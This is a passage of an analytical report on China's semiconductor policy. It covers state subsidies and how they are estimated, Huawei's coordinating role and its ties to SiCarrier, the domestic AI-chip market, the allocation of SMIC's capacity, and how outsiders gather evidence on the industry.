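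The stock market has become another large source of money. The AI chip designers Moore Threads and MetaX listed in Shanghai in December 2025, with Moore Threads raising about 8 billion yuan and MetaX about 4 billion. Biren, a competitor, raised about HK$5.6 billion in Hong Kong the following month. By August 2026 CXMT and YMTC were also turning to the capital markets. Listings bring in private savings and let the Big Fund sell stakes and reuse the money.

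### How much in total?

China publishes no total for its support of the chip industry, and outside estimates differ in what they include. Kennedy (2026), a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that direct government support for the whole industry, from design to packaging, came to $142 billion in China between 2014 and 2023, compared with $39 billion in the United States, $55 billion in South Korea and $47 billion in the European Union. Tom's Hardware points out that this period ends before most of the American CHIPS Act money was paid out and before the Big Fund's third phase began. Adding the third phase's $47.5 billion would raise the Chinese total by a third, but most of that money has only been pledged.

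The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses company accounts to measure state support. Its 2026 database follows 525 large manufacturers, 147 of them Chinese, from 2005 to 2024, and counts grants, tax concessions and finance at below-market rates. According to Reuters' *Global subsidies rebound, especially in China, OECD says* (2026), the method tracks what companies receive rather than what governments say they give. That makes it better suited to China, where Rhodium Group's *Far From Normal* (2025) found state support hard to track. But the database leaves out small and young companies, including many of the toolmakers the chip effort depends on.

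OECD (2026) ranks semiconductors among the most subsidised industries and finds that Chinese manufacturers receive more support relative to revenue than their competitors. Most of the dispute concerns loans. To estimate a loan subsidy, the OECD works out the interest rate that a company would have paid on the open market and subtracts the rate it did pay:

subsidy = loan × (market rate − rate paid)

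Estimates of the subsidy in a below-market loan depend heavily on the rate a market lender would have charged, which nobody can observe. If a company borrows 10 billion yuan at 2.8%, the subsidy is 120 million yuan a year assuming a market rate of 4%, but 20 million assuming 3%.

Zhu and Guo, economists at the China Finance 40 Forum, a Beijing think tank, dispute this step in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China's Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*. They say that the OECD treats China's benchmark lending rate as the lowest rate available and adds a premium for risk. In March 2026 banks made 48.8% of loans below the benchmark, so the benchmark is closer to an average rate. The OECD counts subsidies worth 2.4% of revenue for the Chinese companies it studied. By Zhu and Guo's account, cheap loans make up 1.6 percentage points of that, and without them Chinese companies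 would receive no more subsidy than manufacturers elsewhere.

The criticism weakens the OECD's figure. But state-owned banks do much of China's lending, so the average Chinese rate may be lower than what private lenders would charge. Neither side can tell from company accounts whether it is.

Zhu and Guo also examined the annual reports of more than 5,300 listed companies and found that government subsidies fell from 227 billion yuan in 2022 to 176 billion in 2025, with about two-thirds going to older industries. SMIC's subsidies dropped from nearly 5% of revenue in 2018 to 2.3% in 2025, still nearly eight times the sample average of 0.3%. Zhu and Guo treat share sales as a market-based alternative to subsidies, but that assumption is weak for chips because the state buys many of the shares. Their sample leaves out Huawei, which is not listed.

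Zhu and Guo find that direct subsidies have stopped growing. RAND, an American research organisation, similarly finds that subsidies, tax breaks and government purchases across Chinese industry have levelled off or fallen since about 2022, as local budgets tightened. It also finds that the state now relies more on investment funds, directed credit and instructions to buyers.

Much larger sums may follow. On 6 March 2026 Zheng Shanjie, the head of the planning ministry, said the government would direct hundreds of billions of yuan, possibly up to a trillion, into chips, commercial satellites and computing power, according to Caixin Global's *China's Trillion Yuan Bet on the Future of Semiconductors* (2026). He did not say how much would go to each.

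### Failures, results and the case for patience

The best-known failure is Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, or HSMC. In 2017 its founders, backed by a district government in Wuhan, announced a factory for 14 nm and 7 nm chips at a planned cost of 128 billion yuan. HSMC hired a former head of research at TSMC and bought an immersion DUV machine from ASML, then pledged the machine to a bank as security for a loan. Chinese journalists later found in company records that the majority owner had promised 1.8 billion yuan of capital and paid none of it. In July 2020 the district government disclosed a funding gap large enough to stop construction. It took over the company that autumn, and HSMC dismissed its staff in early 2021 without having produced chips for sale.

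HSMC's case was one of poor local supervision, but corruption also reached the national fund. In July 2022 Party investigators announced inquiries into Ding Wenwu, the Big Fund's general manager, and Lu Jun, a former head of Huaxin Investment Management, which ran the fund's investments. They also detained Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, which controlled YMTC and had defaulted on its bonds in 2020. In 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for corruption. According to TechNode (2019), Unigroup and SMIC topped the OECD's 2019 list of chip companies that received the most government support. Unigroup later collapsed, while SMIC became the country's leading foundry.

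Research on subsidies finds clearer effects on sales than on efficiency. The OECD's 2026 work attributes nearly 60% of Chinese companies' recent gains in overseas market share to state support, a finding that Beijing rejected as one-sided, according to the South China Morning Post. *Picking Winners?* (2022), by Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren, examines companies listed in China between 2007 and 2018. It finds that the state did not tend to choose the more productive companies. After companies received subsidies, even those meant for research, their productivity grew more slowly, though employment rose. The data cover all industries and mostly predate the American controls, so they are better evidence about Chinese grants in general than about the Big Fund's current investments.

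Judgements of the chip effort depend on which chips the analyst has in mind. Kennedy calls it a "disruptive failure" at the leading edge. *The accomplishments and contradictions of China's semiconductor industrial policy*, from IGCC, a University of California institute, credits competition among local governments with much of the growth of an industry whose companies have undercut their East Asian rivals on price. A local government can judge whether a factory for ordinary chips will find customers, because the technology is well known. Money and competition help less with processes that no Chinese company has mastered.

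Chinese officials reply that the hardest work needs investors who can wait. Xu Siwei, chairman of the state investment company China Reform Holdings, argued in the Party journal *Qiushi* in July 2026 that "patient capital", which accepts greater risk and slower returns, would be a source of national strength (Feng 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*). In the Caixin commentary on the trillion-yuan pledge, Gu Wenjun of the consultancy ICwise argued that private investors often avoid chipmaking equipment because it takes so much money and pays off so late.

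Piotech fits the argument that suppliers need the state's backing to raise money. The Big Fund backed the company in 2014, and Chinese factories now widely use its machines for depositing thin films. Its subsidiary Piotech Jianke had revenue of only 1.1 million yuan in the first half of 2025 and lost 37 million, so it would have attracted few private investors without state support. The argument is weaker for suppliers that have already proved themselves, because they can raise money without the state. Fortune Precision, the parts maker that led the purchase of Compart, forecast in 2026 that its first-half profit would rise about tenfold, and by 1 July its share price had gained 395% since the start of the year.

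### Steering buyers

A new chip also needs customers, who find its faults and pay for the next version. Government offices were the first buyers Beijing could direct. In December 2023 a state security-testing centre published a list of approved general-purpose processors for government computers, with chips from Huawei and other Chinese designers. Two years later the *Financial Times* reported that the industry ministry had added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon to an official procurement list for the first time.

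Private technology companies buy far more AI chips than government offices do, and officials have dealt with them less openly. In July 2025 regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei unveils three-year AI chip roadmap as Nvidia faces setbacks in China* (2025). In September the *Financial Times* reported that Beijing had ordered the country's largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips. Shares in Chinese chip companies rose on the news, according to Reuters' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*. In November Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported guidance that data centres with any state funding must use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete must remove foreign ones. The government has published neither order, so outsiders can't tell how many exceptions it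 allows.

Official computing targets are public but less strict. A national action plan from October 2023 set a goal of more than 300 exaflops of computing capacity by 2025, 35% of it for AI (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). Data centres using Nvidia chips would count towards that goal. The city of Beijing's computing plan for 2024–2027 goes further. It aims to be able to build AI data centres entirely from technology under Chinese control by 2027, and it offers subsidies to companies that buy Chinese AI chips.

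The United States' decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China has made little difference so far. Nvidia told investors in its second-quarter report of 2026 that it had begun shipping small batches there, which brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews (2026). American licensing and Chinese pressure both held back sales, but the figure does not show how much each contributed.

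### Shares of the home market

Chinese suppliers have gained a large part of the market that Nvidia lost. The research firm TrendForce forecast in June 2026 that Huawei, Cambricon and other domestic suppliers would take 56% of China's AI-server market that year, up from 46% in 2025. Chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves would take another 23%, up from 20%, and foreign suppliers' share would fall from 34% to 21%. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026), which reports these figures, does not specify whether they are shares of the number of servers or of their value. TrendForce classified chips by who sells them, so an Ascend 910C with Korean memory counts as domestic.

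Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Huawei expected its AI-chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in 2026, based on orders for its 950PR. In July the trade publication Digitimes put the domestic share of the AI-chip market above 50%, though its headline does not specify whether that is by units or revenue. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) adds that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models.

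Which company leads can depend on how market share is measured. If Chinese buyers bought 60 Ascend 950s and 40 of Nvidia's H200s, Huawei's share would be 60% by units. But an Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100-equivalent and an H200 as one, so Huawei would have supplied about 30 of 70 H100-equivalents, or 43% of the computing power. Its share of revenue would depend on prices.

Huawei made the strongest public statement in September 2026, when its chairman Eric Xu said that Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in sales in China. Huawei used its own data, acknowledging in a press release that figures for Nvidia's share are hard to collect, and ServerNews's account does not specify whether the comparison is by units or revenue. The claim is plausible on either measure, because Nvidia was selling so little in China by then. It shows less about how Ascend would fare if buyers could choose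 freely. Xu conceded that Chinese chips perform worse than foreign ones but said their supply is guaranteed. He also said Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand even in China. For now, its sales depend more on how many chips it can get made than on how many buyers Beijing directs to it.

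## Which companies do the work, and what is Huawei's part?

Huawei's chip designers depend on factories that Huawei does not own. SMIC makes chips for Huawei and Huawei's competitors, while other companies supply the chipmaking tools, make the memory and assemble the finished packages. Since 2019, when the United States began requiring licences for sales to Huawei, the company has become involved in nearly all of these businesses.

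### The companies and their owners

| Company | What it does | Main owners and ties to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Designs Ascend AI chips | Employees, through a trade-union committee |
| Cambricon | Designs AI chips | Founder Chen Tianshi; an arm of the Chinese Academy of Sciences holds a stake |
| T-Head | Designs AI chips | Alibaba, a private internet company |
| Hygon | Designs general-purpose and AI processors | Sugon, a supercomputer maker that grew out of the Academy, is the largest shareholder |
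| Biren | Designs AI chips | Founder and outside investors, including state funds |
| SMIC | Foundry | A telecoms group owned by the central government is the largest shareholder; the Big Fund also holds a large stake |
| Hua Hong | Foundry, mostly for older nodes | Shanghai city government |
| SiEn | Foundry linked to Huawei | Qingdao city government |
| Pensun and PXW | Foundries linked to Huawei | Shenzhen city government |
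| CXMT | Memory, including HBM | Investors tied to the city of Hefei; the Big Fund |
| YMTC | Flash memory, used for storage | The Big Fund and Hubei provincial investors |
| XMC | Memory, including HBM | YMTC |
| SwaySure | Memory maker linked to Huawei | Shenzhen city government |
| Naura | Etching, deposition and other tools | Beijing city government |
| AMEC | Mainly etching tools | No controlling shareholder; state investors hold large stakes |
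| SiCarrier | Many kinds of tool | Shenzhen city government |
| Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) | Lithography machines | Companies owned by the city of Shanghai |
| JCET | Packaging | China Resources, a group owned by the central government |
| Tongfu and Huatian | Packaging | Their founders' companies |

State ownership is highest where factories are most expensive. Central or city governments are the main owners of the foundries and several toolmakers. Chip design companies need much less capital, and founders, employees or an internet company own most of them.

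Huawei has no known state shareholder, and there is no evidence that the state appoints its managers. But it is not independent of the government, which has given it money and steered customers towards it. TechRadar reported in July 2026 that a 2019 estimate put the state support Huawei had received over its lifetime at $75 billion.

### Huawei's roles

Huawei's design subsidiary, HiSilicon, develops the Ascend chips and the Kirin processors in Huawei's phones. Huawei wants Ascend chips to be able to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

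Huawei's phones also make it a useful customer for SMIC. Li and Yang (2026) report in *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* that a teardown of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max found a Kirin 9030 made with N+3, SMIC's newest process. A phone processor is much smaller than an AI chip, so each defect ruins less silicon, and a foundry can start a new process more cheaply with phone chips.

Huawei invests in suppliers through Hubble, a firm it set up in 2019. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei found that Hubble had backed more than 60 Chinese chip companies, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Invests in 60+ Chinese Chip Firms* (2025). Nikkei confirmed more than 50 current stakes in a database of company records. One of these companies, Huahai Chengke, makes packaging materials needed for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Most of the stakes are below 10%, too small to give Huawei control.

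Huawei's role in building factories is harder to establish, because other organisations own them on paper. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, described a network of five plants working for Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions*. By May 2025 Digitimes was listing seven companies in such a network. Of these, Qingdao's state-asset agency oversees SiEn, and the state-owned Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group wholly owns the companies in Shenzhen.

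The *Financial Times* reported in the same month that Huawei was leading the development of three plants in Guanlan, a Shenzhen district near its headquarters. SiCarrier and SwaySure ran two of them. Huawei was to run the third itself, making 7 nm phone and Ascend chips, which would be its first attempt to manufacture its own advanced chips. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025), the newspaper expected this plant to need at least another year because Huawei planned to rely heavily on untested Chinese equipment. heise's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* says the newspaper relied on satellite images, site visits and people close to the manufacturers. Satellite images can show how fast a building goes up, but the claim that Huawei leads the work depends on what those people said. TechRadar reports that Huawei has denied a more recent allegation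 that it is building memory plants with SwaySure.

Huawei's broadest role is coordination. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a web of companies and state research institutes across China, with thousands of engineers, which Huawei helps coordinate. Three people told Reuters about this role. Four people familiar with Huawei's operations said it takes part in every step from chip design and tools to manufacturing and finished products. The least certain claim, which only one person made, is that Huawei's chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior Chinese leaders on progress. Huawei did not respond to Reuters' questions.

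By the same account, the government runs the most secret part of the effort, the project to build an EUV machine, so Huawei's authority seems to come from the state, at least on that project. Huawei sends its own employees to factories and research centres around the country. Staff on the chip teams often sleep at work during the week, and Huawei keeps the teams apart so that one doesn't know what another is doing. This protects secrets, but it must also make it harder for engineers to learn from each other's mistakes.

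Design software is a more public example. A designer needs many programs, for instance to lay out a circuit, check its timing and confirm that the foundry can print it, and each must read the files the others produce. The leading Western suppliers sell nearly complete sets, while most Chinese suppliers cover only some of the steps. By November 2026 Huawei had joined several Chinese developers' programs into a working chain and tested it on a real chip project, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). Small software companies have little reason to make their products work with a competitor's, but a customer as large as Huawei can insist on it.

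### How outsiders linked SiCarrier to Huawei

SiCarrier, which began in August 2021, makes chipmaking tools. The Shenzhen city government owns it, according to *Huawei's chipmate SiCarrier seeks US$2.8bil jolt* (2025), a Reuters report in The Star. A press report copied on the industry forum SemiWiki names its main shareholder as Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, which also owns the Huawei-linked plants in the city. Digitimes reported in May 2025 that Huawei had publicly denied any affiliation with SiCarrier, and that SiCarrier had declined to comment.

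The most specific evidence against that denial comes from the American government. In December 2024 BIS added SiCarrier to the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology, and gave "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" as one of the company's other names. *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) also listed SiCarrier among ten companies that BIS considered a significant risk of contributing to Huawei's efforts to make advanced chips. The others include SiEn, SwaySure and Yuliangsheng, a lithography company in Shanghai.

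BIS did not publish the documents behind these findings. A committee of several government departments can add a company by majority vote if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the company threatens American interests, a much lower standard than proof in court. Even so, the alias is an unusually precise claim, and it implies that SiCarrier or part of it was once a Huawei department.

The *Financial Times* also reported that SiCarrier grew out of a Huawei laboratory. Its description of Huawei's wider network drew partly on BIS, so the two accounts are not fully independent. According to the press report on SemiWiki, Huawei and SiCarrier worked together to find the problems that appear when a factory puts a new tool into production.

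Company records also show links outside Shenzhen. In July 2026, the Reuters reporter Potkin found that Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of SiCarrier, shared an address with Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai that has begun to make immersion DUV machines. A person familiar with the matter told her that Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Anyone can check the address, and although unrelated companies sometimes share one, the source's account would explain why these two do.

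The evidence makes it very likely that SiCarrier came out of Huawei and still works closely with it. Nobody has published evidence that Huawei owns shares in SiCarrier, so Huawei's denial could be accurate about ownership but misleading about how the two companies work together.

### The contest for SMIC's wafers

Huawei and its competitors need the same scarce production lines. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider this a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than the ability to design them.

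Cambricon's accounts are consistent with a supply shortage. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 5.99 billion yuan, up 108% from a year earlier, according to *Chinese chipmaker Cabricon sees slowing of growth* (China Economic Review, 2026). But year-on-year growth fell from about 160% in the first quarter to 76% in the second. Those rates imply that revenue rose by less than a tenth between the two quarters, from roughly 2.9 billion yuan to 3.1 billion. *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges* (Li, 2026) puts its gross margin near 55%, which would be high for a company struggling to find customers. Cambricon also faces more competition at home, so a shortage may not fully explain the slowdown. Its profit has kept rising. *Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand* (Peddie, 2026) reports more than 3.7 billion yuan for the first nine months, which implies about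 1.4 billion in the third quarter, up from a quarterly average of under 1.2 billion in the first half.

SMIC does not publish how it divides its advanced wafers among customers. The most detailed figures in circulation come from a July 2026 TMTPost column by a pseudonymous contributor, *华为43%，寒武11%* ("Huawei 43%, Cambricon 11%"). According to the column, Huawei gets 43% of the wafers made on N+2, a 7 nm-class process that preceded N+3, under a five-year contract, and Cambricon gets 9–11%. The column cites no source for these shares and elsewhere puts Cambricon's at 14%.

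The column's percentages also don't match its wafer counts. It puts SMIC's capacity at 70,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, of which Huawei has 15,000 and Cambricon 3,000 to 4,000. That would give Huawei 21% and Cambricon about 5%. The stated percentages are correct only if the total is 35,000. Huawei is plausibly far ahead of Cambricon, but the percentages are too unreliable for estimating chip output.

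The contributor argues that politics decides who gets wafers, through national priorities, state shareholders and the cities that helped pay for SMIC's plants. SMIC makes Cambricon's chips at its plant in Beijing, where the city's state investors owned part of the subsidiary. If those stakes gave the city influence, it may be weaker now, because SMIC acquired the outside investors' 49% in June 2026.

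Ordinary business reasons could produce a similar ranking. Foundries everywhere favour large customers who commit for years and help to correct a new process, and the column says Huawei does both. It reports that Huawei's engineers have worked beside SMIC's production lines for three years, and that Huawei's test chips supplied more than 60% of the data used to raise the yield of N+2. The column gives no source for the 60% figure either.

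Smaller designers look for orders that larger ones cannot fill. In one case the column describes, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, ordered from a small designer called Iluvatar CoreX because Huawei could not deliver and Cambricon had only just resumed supplies. Baidu's chip company, Kunlunxin, had relied mainly on Samsung to make its chips but is moving production to SMIC, adding to the customers waiting for its capacity. The American rule of November 2026 makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign foundries, so others are likely to make the same move.

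### Tools outside lithography

Chinese toolmakers have made more progress in etching, deposition and the other steps around lithography than in lithography itself. SMIC's reliance on multipatterning has helped them because it requires more of their tools. The toolmakers on BIS's December 2024 list include Naura, Piotech (deposition), ACM Research's Shanghai company (wafer cleaning), Hwa Tsing (wafer polishing), Skyverse (wafer inspection) and Kingstone, which makes machines that implant atoms in silicon to change how it conducts. Their listing shows that American officials thought these tools useful to advanced chipmaking, but it does not show how well the tools work.

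Chinese-made tools made up only 11.3% of China's spending on wafer-making equipment in 2024, according to figures from the research firm TechInsights cited by Digitimes. Chinese factories were then stocking up on foreign tools in case of further controls, which probably held the domestic share down. The figure covers all factories and all kinds of tool, so it does not show how much SMIC's most advanced lines depend on Chinese tools.

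By mid-2026 business had improved. Chen (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion*, attributes one of the industry's strongest growth periods in years to spending on AI, new memory factories and the replacement of imported tools. In its unaudited half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (2026), Piotech proposes a dividend of 101.3 million yuan, or 7.54% of net profit. That implies a net profit of about 1.34 billion yuan for the first six months, more than half of what Cambricon earned in the same period. Profit can include gains on investments, so it is only a rough guide to how many tools a company has sold.

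The large toolmakers are also moving into packaging. *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* (Hsiao, 2026) describes them buying companies that work on hybrid bonding, which joins two dies directly at their copper contacts, without the usual solder bumps. The contacts can then be much closer together, so more data can pass between the dies. Huawei promotes denser stacking and connection as a way to improve chips without printing smaller transistors, and calls the idea the Tau scaling law.

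SiCarrier is the newest large competitor. It showed about 30 tools at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025, including etching, deposition and testing equipment. TechInsights' *Inside SiCarrier's Ambitious WFE Roadmap* (2025; WFE means wafer fabrication equipment) found that SiCarrier had already sold some of its measuring and inspection tools to leading Chinese factories. Those tools are a sensible place to start, since a poor measurement is easier to catch and repeat than a badly etched layer. Digitimes doubted that the rest would sell soon, because factories test a new tool at length before using it on wafers they intend to sell.

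### Does it help to have one dominant company?

The argument for Huawei's central position is that faults are hard to trace. When a batch of chips fails, the cause may be the design, the foundry's process or a new Chinese tool, and if three separate companies are responsible, they can blame one another. A company with engineers in all three places can find the problem faster, and it can promise to buy the result. Huawei also has money and experienced people to spare. According to the SemiWiki report, it has recruited from TSMC, Intel and the main foreign toolmakers. A press report copied into the forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II* says that a Huawei task force helped SiEn build two more plants and begin test production of 14 nm chips, which are much more advanced than its earlier products. Test production does not show that SiEn can make these chips at an acceptable yield.

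Huawei may want more than coordination. SemiAnalysis describes its goal as owning the manufacture of logic dies, memory and packaging. That would make it a competitor of companies whose help it now needs, and SiCarrier's plans are already a sign of this. According to Reuters reporting summarised by Verdict, SiCarrier wanted to overtake Naura and AMEC as China's main toolmaker, and was seeking $2.8 billion in its first fundraising. Investors' money and experienced engineers are limited, so SiCarrier will draw some of both away from companies with longer records. Competition could also make Naura and AMEC improve faster, and it is too early to tell which effect is larger.

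Customers have a different reason for caution. A designer has to give its foundry the complete layout of a chip months before the chip goes on sale. TSMC won the trust of competing designers partly by not selling chips of its own. Cambricon or T-Head would take a greater risk with a foundry that Huawei helps to run, even if the city of Shenzhen owns it. Toolmakers pose a milder risk, because their engineers learn a good deal about their customers' processes. SiCarrier's early sales suggest that this worry has not stopped every factory from buying, though a supplier learns less by selling measuring tools than it would by equipping a whole production line.

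Critics also argue that a network built around Huawei gives Washington one obvious target. CSIS, the think tank where Kennedy works, traces how American concern about Huawei spread from 5G networks to chip design and manufacturing. In 2024, Bloomberg's *US said to weigh sanctions against Huawei's secretive Chinese semiconductor supply network* named SiEn, SwaySure, Pensun and CXMT as possible targets. That December, BIS listed the first three, citing their link with Huawei.

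But companies without that link to Huawei fared little better. The same rule covered Naura and Piotech, which BIS accused of helping to produce chips for military use, and XMC, on the ground that it might come to make advanced chips. BIS applied its strictest provision, which extends the licence requirement to some foreign-made equipment, to XMC as well as to SiEn, SwaySure and Pensun.

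## What evidence can outsiders see?

Outsiders tied SiCarrier to Huawei through an American sanctions list, company records and unnamed people. They study the rest of the chip effort in much the same way, from documents, accounts, photographs and purchased chips. Company registers can identify a factory's owner but not its yield, and measuring a chip's transistors with an electron microscope doesn't show how many chips the factory makes.

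### Policy texts, registers, tenders and patents

Analysts collect plans, notices and speeches from government websites and compare the wording from year to year. These texts can show who is formally responsible for a task and which technologies the leadership wants. Researchers used such documents to reconstruct the gallium nitride consortium and its 21 participants. But officials leave out what they consider sensitive, so a more secret consortium may not appear in any public text. Research money has also become harder to trace. MERICS (2024) found that after 2019 the science ministry stopped publishing the value of grants for its national key projects and who had initiated them.

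Company registers list a company's owners, address and registered capital. Commercial services such as Qichacha and Tianyancha collect the entries, and China Observers describes how analysts use them to trace ownership and map suppliers. The registers were especially useful for investigating Aishengna, the state-owned lithography company in Shanghai, which has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations. Potkin learned from corporate records that the company dates from August 2023, that its registered capital is 7 billion yuan, and that its two shareholders are Shanghai Electric Holding and a subsidiary of Shanghai International Trust. She used corporate and recruitment records to find the address it shares with Yuliangsheng, SiCarrier's affiliate.

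She could not learn from the records whether the two companies' engineers work together or how good their machines are, so she needed to ask someone. The 7 billion yuan is also only what the shareholders have promised to pay.

Job advertisements can reveal more than registers because a company has to describe the work to attract the right engineers. They can show where a team works and which skills it lacks, but not whether anyone took the job.

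Patents describe inventions in detail, but patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing. In late 2023 SiCarrier obtained a Chinese patent on quadruple patterning with DUV machines, a way to make 5 nm-class features without EUV. The patent is good evidence that SiCarrier's engineers had studied the problem by then, but it does not show that any factory uses their method. Companies also often keep their most valuable methods secret instead of patenting them.

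Public bodies publish tenders for what they intend to buy, which can show the size of an order but not whether the purchase was made. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 estimate of the country's total supply, used tender documents and other reports to judge how much computing power Chinese companies can rent in American, European and some Asian data centres. After adding the large clusters in Southeast Asia, it estimated about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The range is wide partly because private companies don't have to publish their contracts.

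### Accounts, suppliers' sales and customs data

Companies that sell shares to the public must publish accounts and can face penalties for false ones. This allowed ChinaTalk to count about 53,000 AI chips shipped by Iluvatar CoreX up to the end of June 2025, and about 25,000 by Moore Threads over roughly the same period. It could not do the same for Huawei, China's largest producer, because Huawei is not listed. Even listed chip designers rarely have a reason to name the foundry that makes their chips, and those under American sanctions have a good reason to keep it secret.

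Foreign suppliers' accounts can be better evidence than Chinese ones. Nvidia and AMD report their sales in China, and ChinaTalk is most confident in its estimate of legal imports, about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. It estimates smuggled chips at 452,000, but with a much wider range of 193,500 to 1.35 million.

ChinaTalk's estimate of how many AI chips are smuggled into China depends on which cases investigators and journalists happen to discover. Its simulation for 2025 gave a median of 240,000 H100-equivalents. After news broke that executives at the server maker Supermicro had allegedly schemed to supply Chinese buyers with $2.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, the median rose 30% to 312,000, although smuggling itself had not increased.

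Toolmakers' accounts give an early sign of Chinese factories' plans. Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond individual dies onto a wafer, reports its revenue from China every quarter. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customers accounted for about 27% of Besi's revenue in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. Orders from all countries reached a record €250 million that quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier, so weak sales elsewhere probably don't explain the whole increase in China's share.

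The timing fits Huawei's plan to stack logic dies, but Epoch AI calls the signal noisy because the accounts do not show which customers bought the machines or which chips the machines will be used to make. EV Group's machines matter more for Huawei's plan because they bond whole wafers, but the company is private and publishes no accounts.

Customs statistics record goods by category, value and country, including goods from suppliers that publish nothing themselves. Chinese figures show a surge in imports of lithography machines from the Netherlands in late 2023, shortly before tighter Dutch licensing took effect in January 2024, a sign that factories were stocking up. The statistics don't name the buyer, and a broad category can mix advanced machines with simple ones. Smuggled goods are either missing from the statistics or recorded under a false description.

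### Satellite images, teardowns and roadmaps

Commercial satellites photograph the same site repeatedly, so analysts can date each stage of construction and measure the floor area, which limits how many machines can fit inside. The *Financial Times* used such images in 2025 to follow the plants in Guanlan that it linked to Huawei. Analysts can't tell from these images whether a factory is making good 7 nm chips or still testing its tools.

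In a teardown, engineers buy a device on the open market, remove the chip, X-ray the package to see how the parts fit together and read the markings on the dies. They then cut slices thin enough for an electron beam to pass through, and use the images to measure the spacing of the transistors and wires.

*Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a teardown of the Kirin 9030, the SMIC-made processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. STEEL is an Oregon laboratory that belongs to SemiAnalysis. Its engineers found Samsung memory in one version of the phone and both Samsung and CXMT memory in another, with a code on one CXMT package dating it to the 45th week of 2025. For comparison, they also took apart a chip that TSMC had made on a similar process. They warn that their smallest measurements are approximate because they come from only a few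 cuts. Differences between the two chips are more reliable than either chip's measurements alone.

Teardowns are the best evidence of who made a chip and by what process, but parts can be much older than the product that contains them. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the Canadian company TechInsights found TSMC dies and Korean memory in several samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die matched one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024 and was not a more recent product. The teardown showed what Huawei had obtained earlier, but gave little evidence of what China could make in 2025.

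Outsiders can't work out the yield from a few working chips, because the failures never reach a customer. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that SMIC's N+3 process, which made the small Kirin die, would give low yields on the much larger dies of AI chips. The reasoning is sound in principle, but it is a judgement, because taking a phone chip apart does not measure the defect rate. Epoch AI believes that Huawei is already using N+3 for its Ascend 950 AI chip.

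When nobody outside China has a chip to take apart, analysts may turn to photographs. Epoch AI supported its view of the 950PR's memory with an image said to show the chip, in which what appear to be memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The inference is reasonable if the image is genuine, but that is harder to establish than the origin of a chip that analysts can examine directly.

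Companies disclose some of their plans at technical conferences. In 2026 Huawei presented a roadmap at ISCAS, an engineering conference on circuits and systems. Huawei plans to give the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, memory bandwidth of 14.4 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Epoch AI infers that Huawei expects its suppliers to have high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that falls between two foreign generations, HBM3E and HBM4, by then. The roadmap is evidence of what Huawei expects, but its suppliers may fall short.

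Huawei also chooses which numbers to publish. For a planned system of 15,488 chips, it gave only the combined speed of the links, 34 petabytes a second. That works out to about 2.2 terabytes a second per chip, or 1.1 in each direction. Huawei has not published how fast data can cross from one half of such a system to the other, which would be a better guide to how the system performs on large jobs.

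Company figures may not be comparable with outside ones. Huawei's roadmap lists its 2025 Kirin chip at 155 million transistors per square millimetre, while Epoch AI puts the N+3 process at 113 million. Different ways of counting probably explain the gap, since some parts of a chip are much denser than others.

### Unnamed sources and classified evidence

People inside a project can describe things that no public document records, such as who gives the orders. Potkin's report that Aishengna had begun mass production of lithography machines relied on one person familiar with the matter. The day before, The Information, a technology news outlet, had reported that an unidentified state-backed company in Shanghai was making such machines. It cited two people for the planned deliveries. Reports from two outlets are stronger evidence than a report from one, but readers can't tell whether the outlets'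 sources were independent.

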